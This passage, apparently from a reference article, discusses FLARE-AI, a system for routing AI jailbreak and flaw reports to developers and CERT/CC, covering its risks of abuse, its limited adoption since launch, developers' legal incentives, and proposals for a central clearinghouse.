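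Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the sending system. In their discussion of risks, they do not mention limiting how many reports a person can send or checking that a flaw is real before the report goes out. The person who made up 54 SQLite vulnerabilities got some of them into the CVE List through a public form. Someone like that could use FLARE-AI to send each made-up jailbreak to many organisations at once.

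Requiring reporters to identify themselves would discourage some of this, but also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A daily limit for new reporters would probably do less harm. It would slow down the careless use of AI to write reports, though it would not stop someone willing to create many accounts.

### Adoption since the July 2026 launch

The launch on 1 July was a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the website delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still working on the rest of the routing. Reporters could select other recipients, but had to download the file and send it to them themselves. Longpre and colleagues say that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems, though a company can agree to receive reports without promising to act on them.

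The connection to CERT/CC is the clearest sign of adoption. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI "a concrete first step" but noted that it depends on AI labs choosing to take part. None of the accounts from the project's developers, Carnegie Mellon or these outside critics includes the number of reports received or flaws repaired.

Companies may have a legal reason not to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer might avoid acknowledging a jailbreak report because a record that it knew of the danger could help somebody sue. Sending the report to CERT/CC as well could make it harder to ignore, because an outside organisation would have a copy.

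Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful to many developers, but that reporting schemes can attract too many minor issues and need the backing of credible organisations. Members of the FLARE-AI group have advised on the House bill that would have NIST maintain a national database of AI flaws. If the bill passed, the database could store the reports permanently, and NIST could compare new reports with old ones if it had the staff.

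Knight compared FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages at online services. Downdetector combines these reports, so it can show that thousands of people have the same problem. FLARE-AI currently passes reports on without collecting them, so it cannot do this.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier and more ambitious proposal from some of the people behind FLARE-AI, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard reports to everyone affected. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would do more still. Its staff would check how serious each jailbreak was with outside specialists' help, notify all the affected companies at once, agree on a limited period of secrecy, and publish how long each company took to fix its models. FLARE-AI could supply reports to such an organisation, which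 would need its own staff and money.
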